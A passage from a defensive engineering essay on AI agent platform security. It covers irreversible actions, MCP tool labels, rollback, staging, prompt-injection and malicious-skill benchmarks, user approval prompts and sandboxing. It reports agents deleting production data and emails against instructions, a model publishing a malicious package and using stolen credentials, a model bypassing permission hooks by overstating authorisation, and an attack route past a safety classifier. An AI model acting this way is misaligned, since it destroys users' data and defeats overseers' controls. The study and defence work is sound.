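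Grigorev got the data back with help from Amazon's support staff. The deletion wasn't reversible for him under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because he depended on other people to restore the data. A copy in a separate account, for which neither Terraform nor the agent had credentials, would have made the deletion reversible.

At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, one action fell into two classes on the same day. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted his company's production database and its volume-level backups. In the hosting company Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything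 in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access.

Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion. The agent used the API, where the deletion took effect immediately. It also affected the backups, which then appeared unavailable to the customer, PocketOS. PocketOS could not undo the deletion itself, but Railway kept separate off-site copies for disaster recovery and was able to restore the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups.

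### A researcher's inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had tested OpenClaw for weeks on a low-stakes inbox before connecting it to her main one in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

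Yue, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, says the larger inbox filled the context window. The runtime then compressed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait.

Whether deleted mail can be recovered depends on how the agent deletes it. Mail in a bin folder can be restored until somebody empties the bin, while recovering permanently deleted mail takes the provider's help or a separate backup. A platform can guarantee that the agent's deletions go to the bin by giving it permission to move mail there but not to purge it. Unlike Yue's instruction, that limit would have survived the compression, because it isn't text in the context window. The platform also needs a stop button that works from any device the customer owns.

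### Disclosures, messages, packages and access

Several of the worst irreversible actions add something without removing anything, though teams tend to think of deletion first. Disclosing a secret is the clearest case. If invoice-reader's script sends a password to its author, the bookkeeper can change the password, which stops later use but doesn't undo whatever the author did in the meantime. If the script sends her suppliers' correspondence or last year's prices, she can't change those. Waghmare and Sufi don't let a platform use a backup to justify lowering the class of a disclosure, since restoring a file doesn't erase what people have learned from reading it.

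A tool that only reads can still disclose data, because fetching a web page sends its address to an outside server, and the address can contain data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different approval rules would have paused them. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. A rule requiring approval before every write would have caught 18 of these actions. A second rule, which also treated web requests as possible disclosures once the agent had read data, would have caught all 29 and added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The entire improvement came from treating web requests this way, so it may be smaller on a platform with different tools.

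Deleting a sent message doesn't make the recipient forget it. A correction can compensate for a wrong date, but not for a supplier's confidential prices sent to a competitor. Some tools send messages as a side effect, such as a calendar that emails everyone when an event moves. Waghmare and Sufi classify these actions by whether the calendar entry can be restored, but acknowledge that a reviewer who counts the notification might choose a higher class. It is safer for a platform to count the notification.

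Published software can spread before anyone withdraws it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package, and it published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI.

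PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Removing the package restored the index but didn't undo its effects on those 15 systems, so the publication was irreversible. A platform can make such a step recoverable only by holding it back, for example by sending new packages to a private index until someone approves their release.

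Granting access is reversible only until someone uses it, even though the permission itself is easy to withdraw. If the agent shares a folder with an outsider, the platform can withdraw the permission but can't recover files the outsider has already copied. An outsider with administrator rights may also have created further accounts. The platform can establish whether anyone has used the access only if it logs every use.

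### The action inventory

A team can find these actions by working through the platform systematically:

1. List every operation of every tool, together with the arguments that change its effect. "Delete an email" is two entries if one option skips the bin.
2. For custom code, list the permissions it holds. A script may use network access for anything the network allows, so a list of the calls it makes today is not enough.
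3. For each entry, record its scope, the delay before anyone would notice a mistake, the means of recovery, and who controls that means.
4. Assign the worst class that any permitted argument could produce, and treat anything unknown as irreversible.
5. Try the recovery on a test copy. Then try to destroy the backup with the agent's own credentials.

For the bookkeeper's platform, before any of the protections below, the result might look like this:

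| Action or permission | Scope | Delay before anyone notices | Means of recovery | Who controls it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change bills.csv | One file, and whatever pay-run pays from it | Up to a week | Earlier version of the file | Platform | Reversible until pay-run reads it |
| Move emails to the bin | Whole mailbox | Hours or days | Restore from the bin | Mail provider, and the agent if it may empty the bin | Reversible until the bin is empty |
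| Delete stored files for good | Whole file store | Months, until somebody wants the file | Backup under separate credentials | Platform | Reversible with that backup, otherwise irreversible |
| Pay a supplier | Account balance | Days | Refund | Payee and banks | Compensable if the payee is honest, otherwise irreversible |
| Email a supplier | Anyone with an address | Minutes, or never | Correction | Recipient | Compensable for a slip, irreversible for a disclosure |
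| Share a folder with an outsider | Everything in the folder | Months | Withdraw access | Platform for the setting, nobody for copies | Irreversible once the outsider has opened it |
| Write to the memory file | Every later session | Weeks | Delete the entry | Platform | Reversible, but payments made because of it are not |
| Network access for the script | Everything the script can read | Possibly never | Replace exposed keys | Nobody, for the data itself | Irreversible |

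The value in the delay column can change an action's class. Suppose a mistake goes unnoticed for a time *d*, restoring takes *r*, and the platform keeps the old state for *w*. Recovery works only if *d* + *r* < *w*. With a 48-hour window, a volume that an agent deletes at 5 p.m. on Friday is permanently gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anybody is back at work. The bookkeeper may not need a missing invoice until the end of the tax year, when a 30-day bin will no longer have it.

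Testing matters because a documented undo can be incomplete. The catalogue listed a Git commit as restorable by a standard reset. When Waghmare and Sufi tried this during an unfinished merge, the reset restored the branch and the files but lost the record of the merge. Closing a browser tab turned out to be several different actions, because what could be recovered depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three.

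Two people should fill in the table, because reviewers disagree. When Sufi used AI suggestions to rate 148 of the tools, his ratings matched the catalogue for 75, and he chose a higher class for 67 of the other 73. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The recovery and control columns make those assumptions explicit.

### Why a tool's own label is not enough

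An MCP server can attach annotations to each tool, which may help a platform find actions that cannot be undone. They include readOnlyHint, for a tool that changes nothing, and destructiveHint, for one whose changes destroy something. A tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive, not read-only, and not safe to repeat. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post by the project's maintainers, says that all annotations are hints and that clients must not trust them unless they trust the server.

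A hostile server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, and nothing in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) compares the label with the tool's behaviour. A platform that relies on the label is trusting the same person it is trying to restrain. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label that couldn't be trusted.

A partial answer is to let untrusted labels make the runtime more cautious but never less. An attacker who labels a harmless tool as destructive gains little beyond annoying the user. The runtime can ask for approval when a stranger's server marks a tool destructive, but it shouldn't skip approval because that server marks a tool read-only. It can rely more on labels from a company's own servers, for example to enforce a rule that no destructive tool runs without approval.

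Even honest labels can miss irreversible actions, because "destructive" and "irreversible" mean different things. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Sending an email adds a message and publishing a package adds a package, so an honest developer could mark both as non-destructive. The openWorldHint annotation, which marks tools that deal with outside parties, would catch many such cases, but no annotation indicates whether an action can be compensated for afterwards.

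Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two. The translated class differed from the one in their catalogue for 118 tools. Of the 98 comparable tools that the catalogue lists as irreversible, 14 would have run without an approval request under the hints. The catalogue is a draft, so some of those 14 may be misclassified there. A platform should still write its own inventory and keep enforcement in the runtime, where an extension's author can't edit it.

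### Soft deletion and snapshots

Soft deletion hides data for a set period before destroying it. It takes few resources and would have prevented the crisis at PocketOS. It has to apply to every way of deleting the data, including old API endpoints, and to backups as well as originals. The agent must not have permission to shorten the period or permanently delete the hidden data.

Snapshots save a whole environment so that the runtime can return to it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that its prototype rolled back all 20 failures the researchers induced. It reports a 14.5% increase in running time, but its timings, 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, imply about 39%. Copying a 250 MB folder accounted for most of the added time. Newer systems save only what has changed, and *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 1–3%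 on system and database administration tasks.

A snapshot can restore only what the platform controls. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents completed more long engineering tasks when they could return to an earlier checkpoint, but its system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the bookkeeper's platform rewinds to Friday morning, it restores the files but doesn't reverse the payments made since then. The restored agent has no memory of those payments and may make them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, adds that restoring a checkpoint can bring back authority that was meant to lapse. The platform should therefore keep its record of payments and revoked permissions outside the snapshot.

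Rolling back can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases that had them. Merging the versions removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

Restoring an earlier state doesn't help much if the agent then repeats its mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These counts are approximate because a language model annotated the runs.

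### Compensation and retries

The platform can record a compensating action each time the agent changes something in an outside service. Planarian does this with a proxy between the agent and the service. Before an agent overwrites a database row, for example, the proxy saves the old values so that it can write them back. This works only if the service offers a suitable opposite action and somebody has programmed it. An undo button should show which steps it can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes such a display, warns against giving users the illusion that everything is reversible.

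Compensation is easier when the agent doesn't do things twice. Suppose pay-run sends a payment, the bank makes it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault in 12 workflows. Agents completed 83.5% of normal runs, but when a confirmation went missing, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. The main study used two small open models, though a follow-up with commercial models found the same kind of gap.

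The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Retrying without keys had duplicated 60% of the subscription charges and 35% of the wire transfers, and adding keys eliminated the duplicates in both workflows. Across all 12 workflows, however, keys reduced duplicates only from 53% to 45% of trials, because half of the simulated services could not recognise repeats.

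Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that a conventional program resends the same request, but an agent's model rewrites it, perhaps with a slightly different description. A key computed from the text would then change. The runtime should derive the key from something stable, such as the supplier and invoice number, and never let the model choose it.

### Staging and delayed commit

A platform can stop an irreversible action only before it happens. Railway's dashboard, for instance, collects changes and shows the user the differences before it applies any of them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a whole task. Its runtime makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds messages, payments and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which results each action drew on. When the task is complete, the runtime checks everything together and either releases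 it all or discards it all.

Checking the whole task catches harm that isn't visible in any single step, such as a secret in a log that ends up in a summary and then in a chat message. Chen and colleagues assembled 45 risky workflows, and an unprotected agent carried out every forbidden action in them. Existing defences stopped 14. Cordon stopped all 45, and its median rollback time was about four milliseconds.

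This design starts a new transaction for each new task, but invoice-reader may write bills.csv on Tuesday and pay-run may read it on Friday. Unless the platform stores the file's origin, Friday's check won't show that the account number came from a supplier's PDF. Circumstances can also change while an action waits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies checks made just before such a commit and notes that a simple version check also reacts to harmless changes. Before releasing a payment, the runtime should check again that the invoice is unpaid and the supplier is still approved, but it should ignore an edit to the supplier's phone number.

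### Blocking and caps

A platform could refuse every action that has no undo path, but this prevents a lot of useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches for a sequence of steps to reverse a proposed call. It scores the sequence by its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero, and it blocks calls that score below 0.8. The gate was tested with six models on three kinds of customer service task, and average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The gains were largest for weaker models handling airline bookings. On retail tasks, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they may miss damage that the gate stopped. But pay-run exists to make payments, so it could not do its job if a gate blocked them all.

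If a platform asks for approval instead, people may see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Under Waghmare and Sufi's policy, 651 of 770 successful harmless runs would have paused at least once.

Caps allow the action but limit the damage. If a platform caps an agent's payments at $2,000 a day and somebody checks the account weekly, a fault can cost about $14,000 before anyone sees it. The cap has to apply to all of the customer's skills and sessions combined, or an attacker could split one large payment among several. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would likewise have stopped Yue's agent long before it reached 200. Caps do little to protect secrets, because one stolen key can be enough for an attacker.

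The inventory settles several design choices for the bookkeeper's platform. The agent can edit files freely, because the platform keeps old versions where no skill can reach them. Payments wait in an outbox until the next working morning. They are subject to a daily cap, and each has a key based on the invoice number. Invoice-reader's script gets no network access, because the platform could not retrieve any data the script sent out.

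## Can the model's judgement or the user's approval serve as the boundary?

Most routes in the authority graph run through the agent, so an attack along them works only if the model follows a harmful instruction. Many platforms then ask the user to approve the action before it goes ahead. If the model always refused, or the bookkeeper always clicked "Deny" at the right moment, the platform could leave those routes in place. Both do stop attacks, but the threat model depends on how often they fail and how much an attacker can increase that rate.

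### Why the model looks like the right place for the check

A permission rule checks an action against a list. If pay-run may email suppliers, the rule allows a message that confirms a payment, but it also allows one with a competitor's price list attached. Telling them apart requires reading the message, the bookkeeper's request and the skill's instructions together, and the model is the only part of the platform that does this. The model can also refuse harmful actions that nobody thought to write a rule against.

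*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual defences against prompt injection don't fit skills. Those defences look for instructions in places that should hold only data, but a skill consists of instructions, so a defence has to find the bad one among many good ones. The same instruction can also be good or bad depending on the context. An instruction to share a summary with the team is fine for internal documentation, but it causes a leak if the agent has been working with passwords.

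### What agents did with malicious skills

Zhuang and colleagues ran agents on AgentTrap's 91 malicious and 50 benign tasks. In each task the user makes an ordinary request, such as drafting a status email, and any attack is part of the installed skill's normal workflow. They decided in advance what evidence would count as a successful attack, and directed the dangerous steps at fake servers and credentials. Each model ran with a minimal set of tools, and some also ran inside a full runtime such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Every agent's actions went through the same controlled execution layer.

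| Model | Runtime | Attacks carried out | Explicitly blocked | Neither | Carried out, as a share of the two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 11 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 97% |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 63 | 96% |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 | 96% |
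| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 44 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 | 37% |

Sonnet carried out nearly twice as many attacks inside Claude Code as it did with minimal tools, and it also blocked nearly twice as many, because fewer tasks fell in the "neither" column. With minimal tools, it often worked through a task without either taking the harmful step or refusing it. In Claude Code it got further into the malicious workflows, so the number of tasks with a clear outcome rose from 47 to 89. Its judgement seems to have hardly changed, since the last column shows that it went along with the attack in a little over a third of those tasks in both setups. Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini follow the same pattern, with much worse results.

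Zhuang and colleagues call their results diagnostic, not causal, and the tasks that Sonnet reached only in Claude Code may have been easier or harder than the others. Still, a team that tests a model with a bare tool interface can mistake an agent that doesn't get very far for one that refuses, so it should test in the runtime its customers will use. With minimal tools, Sonnet also refused 5 of the 50 benign tasks, though it refused none in Claude Code.

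The models were best at catching recognisable attacks, such as hidden instructions, encoded payloads and requests to get round safety rules. They did worst with changes to the system, poisoned configuration and abuse of MCP connections, which resemble ordinary set-up work. In one task, the user wanted a simple new skill, but the packaging script also left an AGENTS.md file that could steer later sessions. In another, an email template added a hidden recipient, and some agents kept it. If invoice-reader added one to the bookkeeper's emails, a stranger would get a copy of her supplier correspondence, and the change would look like a delivery setting.

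This pattern is bad for a platform because attacks can persist after the session ends through settings and instruction files. Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they spread attacks over several skills. Attacks succeeded most often when the harm was presented plausibly, and least often when models' safety training covered that kind of harm heavily. Claude Opus 4.6 still carried out 76.5% of these attacks on average, probably because each skill on its own contained little to refuse.

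### Warning the model in advance

A platform could try to improve the model's judgement by telling it what the company forbids. Schmotz and colleagues tested this by planting harmful instructions in 23 skills and pairing them with user tasks to make 202 cases. Some instructions were obviously harmful, such as encrypting the user's files and sending the password away. Whether others were harmful depended on context, such as backing up each document to an outside server, which a company might want.

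They ran the contextual cases under three conditions: with no policy, with a system prompt that forbade the action, and with one that approved it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. A high figure in the "approved" column is good, because the agent should do what the company has approved.

| Model | No policy | Forbidden | Approved | Obvious harm |
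|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6 | 56.8 | 85.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6 | 45.3 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 8.5 |

The warning helped every model here, and GPT-5.2 a great deal, but Gemini 3 Flash still carried out more than half of the forbidden actions. Opus 4.5 instead mistook the company's approval for part of the attack and almost never did what it had permission to do. Both failures seem to have the same cause, since the policy and the skill reach the model in the same stream of text.

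An attacker can also undo much of the warning's benefit. With the warning in place, adding one hostile sentence to the skill's description raised the rate from 26.1% to 43.7%, averaged over three models. Moving the harmful step out of SKILL.md and into a script raised success on contextual cases from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the agent ran the script without checking it. This matters for invoice-reader, which depends on a script.

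Haiku 4.5 seems the safest model in the table, but it completed only about 65% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5. The Haiku model in AgentTrap also carried out 72 of 91 attacks inside Claude Code. A model's rate on one set of attacks is a poor guide to its rate on another, so a platform can't copy a figure from a benchmark into its own threat model.

### Newer models

The models above predate the summer of 2026. Some newer models resist attacks much better, at least when the attack arrives in a document or a web page. The table compares two of these newer models on three tests.

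| Test | Where the attack sits | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, one attempt | Content the agent reads | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| The same, within 15 attempts | Content the agent reads | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| EvoRiskBench | Nine routes, including files, memory, MCP servers and skills | 4.4% | 49.1% |
| MMSkillRisk, in Codex | Text of a skill | Not tested | 59.3% |
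| MMSkillRisk, in Codex | Images in a skill | Not tested | 81.5% |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published in July. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with government institutes and model developers, using 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent across 129 scenarios. It also cites OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

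An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still succeed often if the attacker can retry. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 63% when the attacker had 100 attempts. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with its thinking mode on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, down from 7.03% for Opus 4.8, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, reduced that to four scenarios.

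Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, because an attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That reasoning is fair for the dishonest supplier, but it doesn't hold for a skill's author, who can install the same agent at home, rewrite SKILL.md until the attack works, and publish only that version.

The evidence on hostile skills is also less encouraging. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested 36 malicious skill packages in 108 cases, hiding the harmful step either in a skill's text or in its teaching images, such as annotated screenshots. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the harmful step more often when it was hidden in an image. In 72.2% of the image cases, it carried out the attack and finished the user's task, so a user who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong.

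Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRiskBench*, ran 450 attacks against nine combinations of model and runtime. They kept an attack only if it had worked in at least two of three trial runs, which raises the success rates, although a real attacker could select attacks in the same way. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 4.4% of the time on average, but when the hostile instruction came over the network and aimed to destroy something, it succeeded in 17 of 30 runs, including all ten in Claude Code. Opus 5 also completed only 27% of the users' tasks in Codex and 30% in OpenClaw, against 73% in Claude Code, so some of its resistance in those two runtimes may be due to the agent ceasing to work.

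Some products add a second model to judge the first. Claude Code's auto mode pairs Anthropic's probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an injected instruction has to get past both. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that Anthropic has made this mode the default. He also reports an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it beats the mode 80% of the time. Auto mode did not check what a command would load, so a harmless-looking command could load and run a file from an archive the agent had just downloaded.

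The model can also weaken a check without any attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as Anthropic's most robust so far on the prompt injection benchmark. But it also reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases of it starting subagents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Such a bypass could still do harm if the hook was what kept the agent away from the payments API.

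### What the user sees

The other possible boundary is the user's approval. Platforms typically ask for it through a trust dialog when the user opens a project or installs an extension, and through permission prompts while the agent works. One click on a trust dialog can approve a lot, as when Claude Code started hooks and MCP servers that the dialog hadn't mentioned.

Permission prompts are narrower but often no easier to understand. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, and some products ask only whether to allow an action, with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a set-up script. Approving it permits whatever the script contains. If the bookkeeper's platform asked "Run extract.py on invoice-0417.pdf?",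 she could not tell that the script also reads her file store.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of the requests if 93% were reasonable. The useful measure is how often users approve harmful requests.

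*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether user approval can serve as the boundary. In that study, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of work in which it tried to do things beyond the original request. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that the people who wrote rules blocked less of the overreach than either other group, and that a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time. Rule-writing failed partly because participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they faced the same decisions later.

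### Too many prompts

Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. People tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys, so the true figures are probably worse. In the smaller study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

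"Always Allow" spares the user further approval prompts, but it also removes the check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to decide.

Even attentive people rely on rules of thumb that an attacker can use. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, although read-only tools can leak data too. 58.9% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, access that the bookkeeper granted on her first day. The respondents work with software for a living, so she would presumably find a raw command harder to judge than they did.

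### Prompts that are worth reading

A reasonable defence of prompts is that most platforms use them badly. People pay attention when something stands out. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. A platform can use this by asking rarely, and only about actions from the inventory whose consequences it couldn't reverse.

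*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to a specific effect. On 97 harmless tasks, they averaged 0.75 prompts per task and never blocked legitimate work. The approvers and their fatigue were simulated, so this shows that such a design can interrupt users rarely, but not that real people would decide well. In the fatigue simulations, fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were about things that mattered. Prompts also didn't stop actions the policy already allowed, so an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded until the policy limited the total.

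For the bookkeeper, a prompt before each of 40 weekly payments would soon become a reflex. Suppose the platform instead asks only when a payee's details change, perhaps once a month:

> Pay Hart Supplies $4,120? This bank account is new. Your last six payments to Hart Supplies went to a different account.

This gives her a fact she can check and a reason to check it. The runtime has to write the message from the payment's actual arguments and its own records, because a model that has already followed a hostile invoice might repeat the invoice's description of the change as a routine update.

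Narrower choices help too. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions, such as emailing only addresses at one company, 3.5 times as often when the prompt offered them in a convenient form. A team can test its own wording using the set-up from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions on one of four screens. Two of the screens contain the same facts, one in chronological order and the other arranged around the action's consequences, so comparing them isolates the effect of layout. The decisions should include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because a screen that makes people refuse everything is also useless.

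### How much weight each can bear

Suppose a fraudster sends one hostile invoice to each of 10,000 firms on the platform. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, 20 agents would follow its instructions, compared with 310 at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%. The real rates would depend on the attack, but a difference that large is a very good reason to choose the more resistant model. Even with that model, 20 agents would try to pay the fraudster, and the platform can't know in advance which ones.

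A threat model can therefore use the model's refusals and the requirement for user approval to lower its estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, but it should still include the attack route. The two safeguards aren't fully independent, since a good pretext may persuade both the model and the user.

A simple way to find out what else a platform needs is to review the action inventory again, assuming that the model follows every instruction it reads and the user approves every prompt. Any irreversible action that is still possible needs a limit that doesn't depend on either of them. For pay-run, a warning in the system prompt would fail under these assumptions, but the daily cap and the list of approved suppliers would still work, provided neither the agent nor a single click can change them.

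Some decisions will always need a person, because no rule can establish whether a new supplier is genuine. For these, the platform depends on the bookkeeper. It can make her job easier by keeping the first payment to a new account small and asking her to ring the supplier on a number she already had. It can also hold each payment until she answers. If the approval hook crashes, the runtime should still hold the payment, regardless of any model output about her wishes.

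## Where should custom code run, and what does isolation stop?

If the model follows every instruction and the bookkeeper approves every prompt, invoice-reader's script will run no matter what it contains. The harm it can do depends on what it can reach from where it runs. Even a strong sandbox, such as a separate virtual machine, can't protect a password that somebody has copied into it, so a team should identify the asset it needs to protect before choosing a boundary to keep the code away from that asset.

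| Asset | What keeps the script away from it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's other files | A file system that holds only the PDF in question | A network block, since the script could still delete files |
| The payments key | Leaving the key out of the sandbox's files and environment variables | A stronger sandbox with the key inside |
| Another customer's data | A separate kernel for each customer | File rules alone, since a flaw in a shared kernel can bypass them |
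| The contents of the invoice | A block on outgoing connections | File rules, since the script has to read the invoice |
| The correct account number in the script's output | No sandbox | Any of the above |

Only the third row depends much on the type of sandbox. The types differ mainly in how much of the kernel the script shares with everyone else. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory and devices.

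### Seven places to run a script

A script that runs under the user's own account has no isolation and can open whatever the user can. An operating-system process sandbox restricts the script but keeps it on the same machine and kernel. On macOS, Seatbelt checks the script's requests against a set of rules. On Linux, tools such as bubblewrap limit which parts of the file system the script can see.

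A container gives the script its own file system, process list and network interface, usually with caps on memory and processor time. The script's requests still go to the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose every container on the machine. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the script and the host's kernel. It handles most of the script's requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel.

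Firecracker, which Amazon built to run customers' code in its cloud, starts a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The processor keeps the virtual machine's memory apart from the host's, and Firecracker emulates only a few hardware devices, which leaves an attacker less code to exploit.

WebAssembly is an instruction format that began in web browsers. A WebAssembly module has a private block of memory and can affect anything outside that memory only through functions that the host program provides. For example, it can't open files unless the host provides a function for opening them. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) uses this approach to run MCP tools.

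Finally, the code can stay on its developer's server, as it did with the ChatGPT plugins of 2023–24. It then can't reach the platform's machines, but the developer receives every invoice the agent sends and can change the code at any time while the pinned skill folder stays the same.

| Where the code runs | What it shares with the host | What an escape takes | Start-up | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
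| User's own account | Nearly everything | Nothing | None | Full |
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | A gap in the rules, a kernel flaw, or an outside program that runs what the script wrote | Milliseconds | High, except for programs that need blocked files |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw or a careless setting | Tenths of a second | High for Linux programs |
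| gVisor | A small part of the kernel's interface | Usually one flaw in gVisor and another in the layer beneath it | Much like a container | Good, but some requests are slow or unsupported |
| Firecracker | The processor, and the software that runs virtual machines | A flaw in either of them, or in Firecracker | About an eighth of a second | High for Linux programs, on suitable hardware |
| WebAssembly | The program that runs the module | A flaw in that program, or a function that does too much | Milliseconds or less | Low, since the code must be compiled for it |
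| Developer's server | Nothing | Nothing, for data the agent has already sent | A network round trip | Full |

The start-up figures are orders of magnitude and leave out the time a script needs to load its own libraries.

The bookkeeper's platform runs strangers' scripts for many customers on shared machines, so a flaw in a shared kernel could expose every customer's invoices. This points to a small virtual machine for each customer, or gVisor where the hardware can't run one. Starting a new virtual machine for each of 40 weekly invoices would add only five seconds a week, based on Amazon's figure of 125 milliseconds per start.

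The platform should discard each machine after use, or restore it to a clean state. Restoring has become fast enough to do after every invoice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes DeltaBox, a system that saves and restores an agent's state in under ten milliseconds by storing only what has changed.

Coding agents on laptops tend to rely on process sandboxes, because the machine usually holds one person's data and the agent has to work with that person's files and installed programs. This is a reasonable choice, but it leaves many other programs within reach of whatever the agent writes.

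### Why files and the network need limits together

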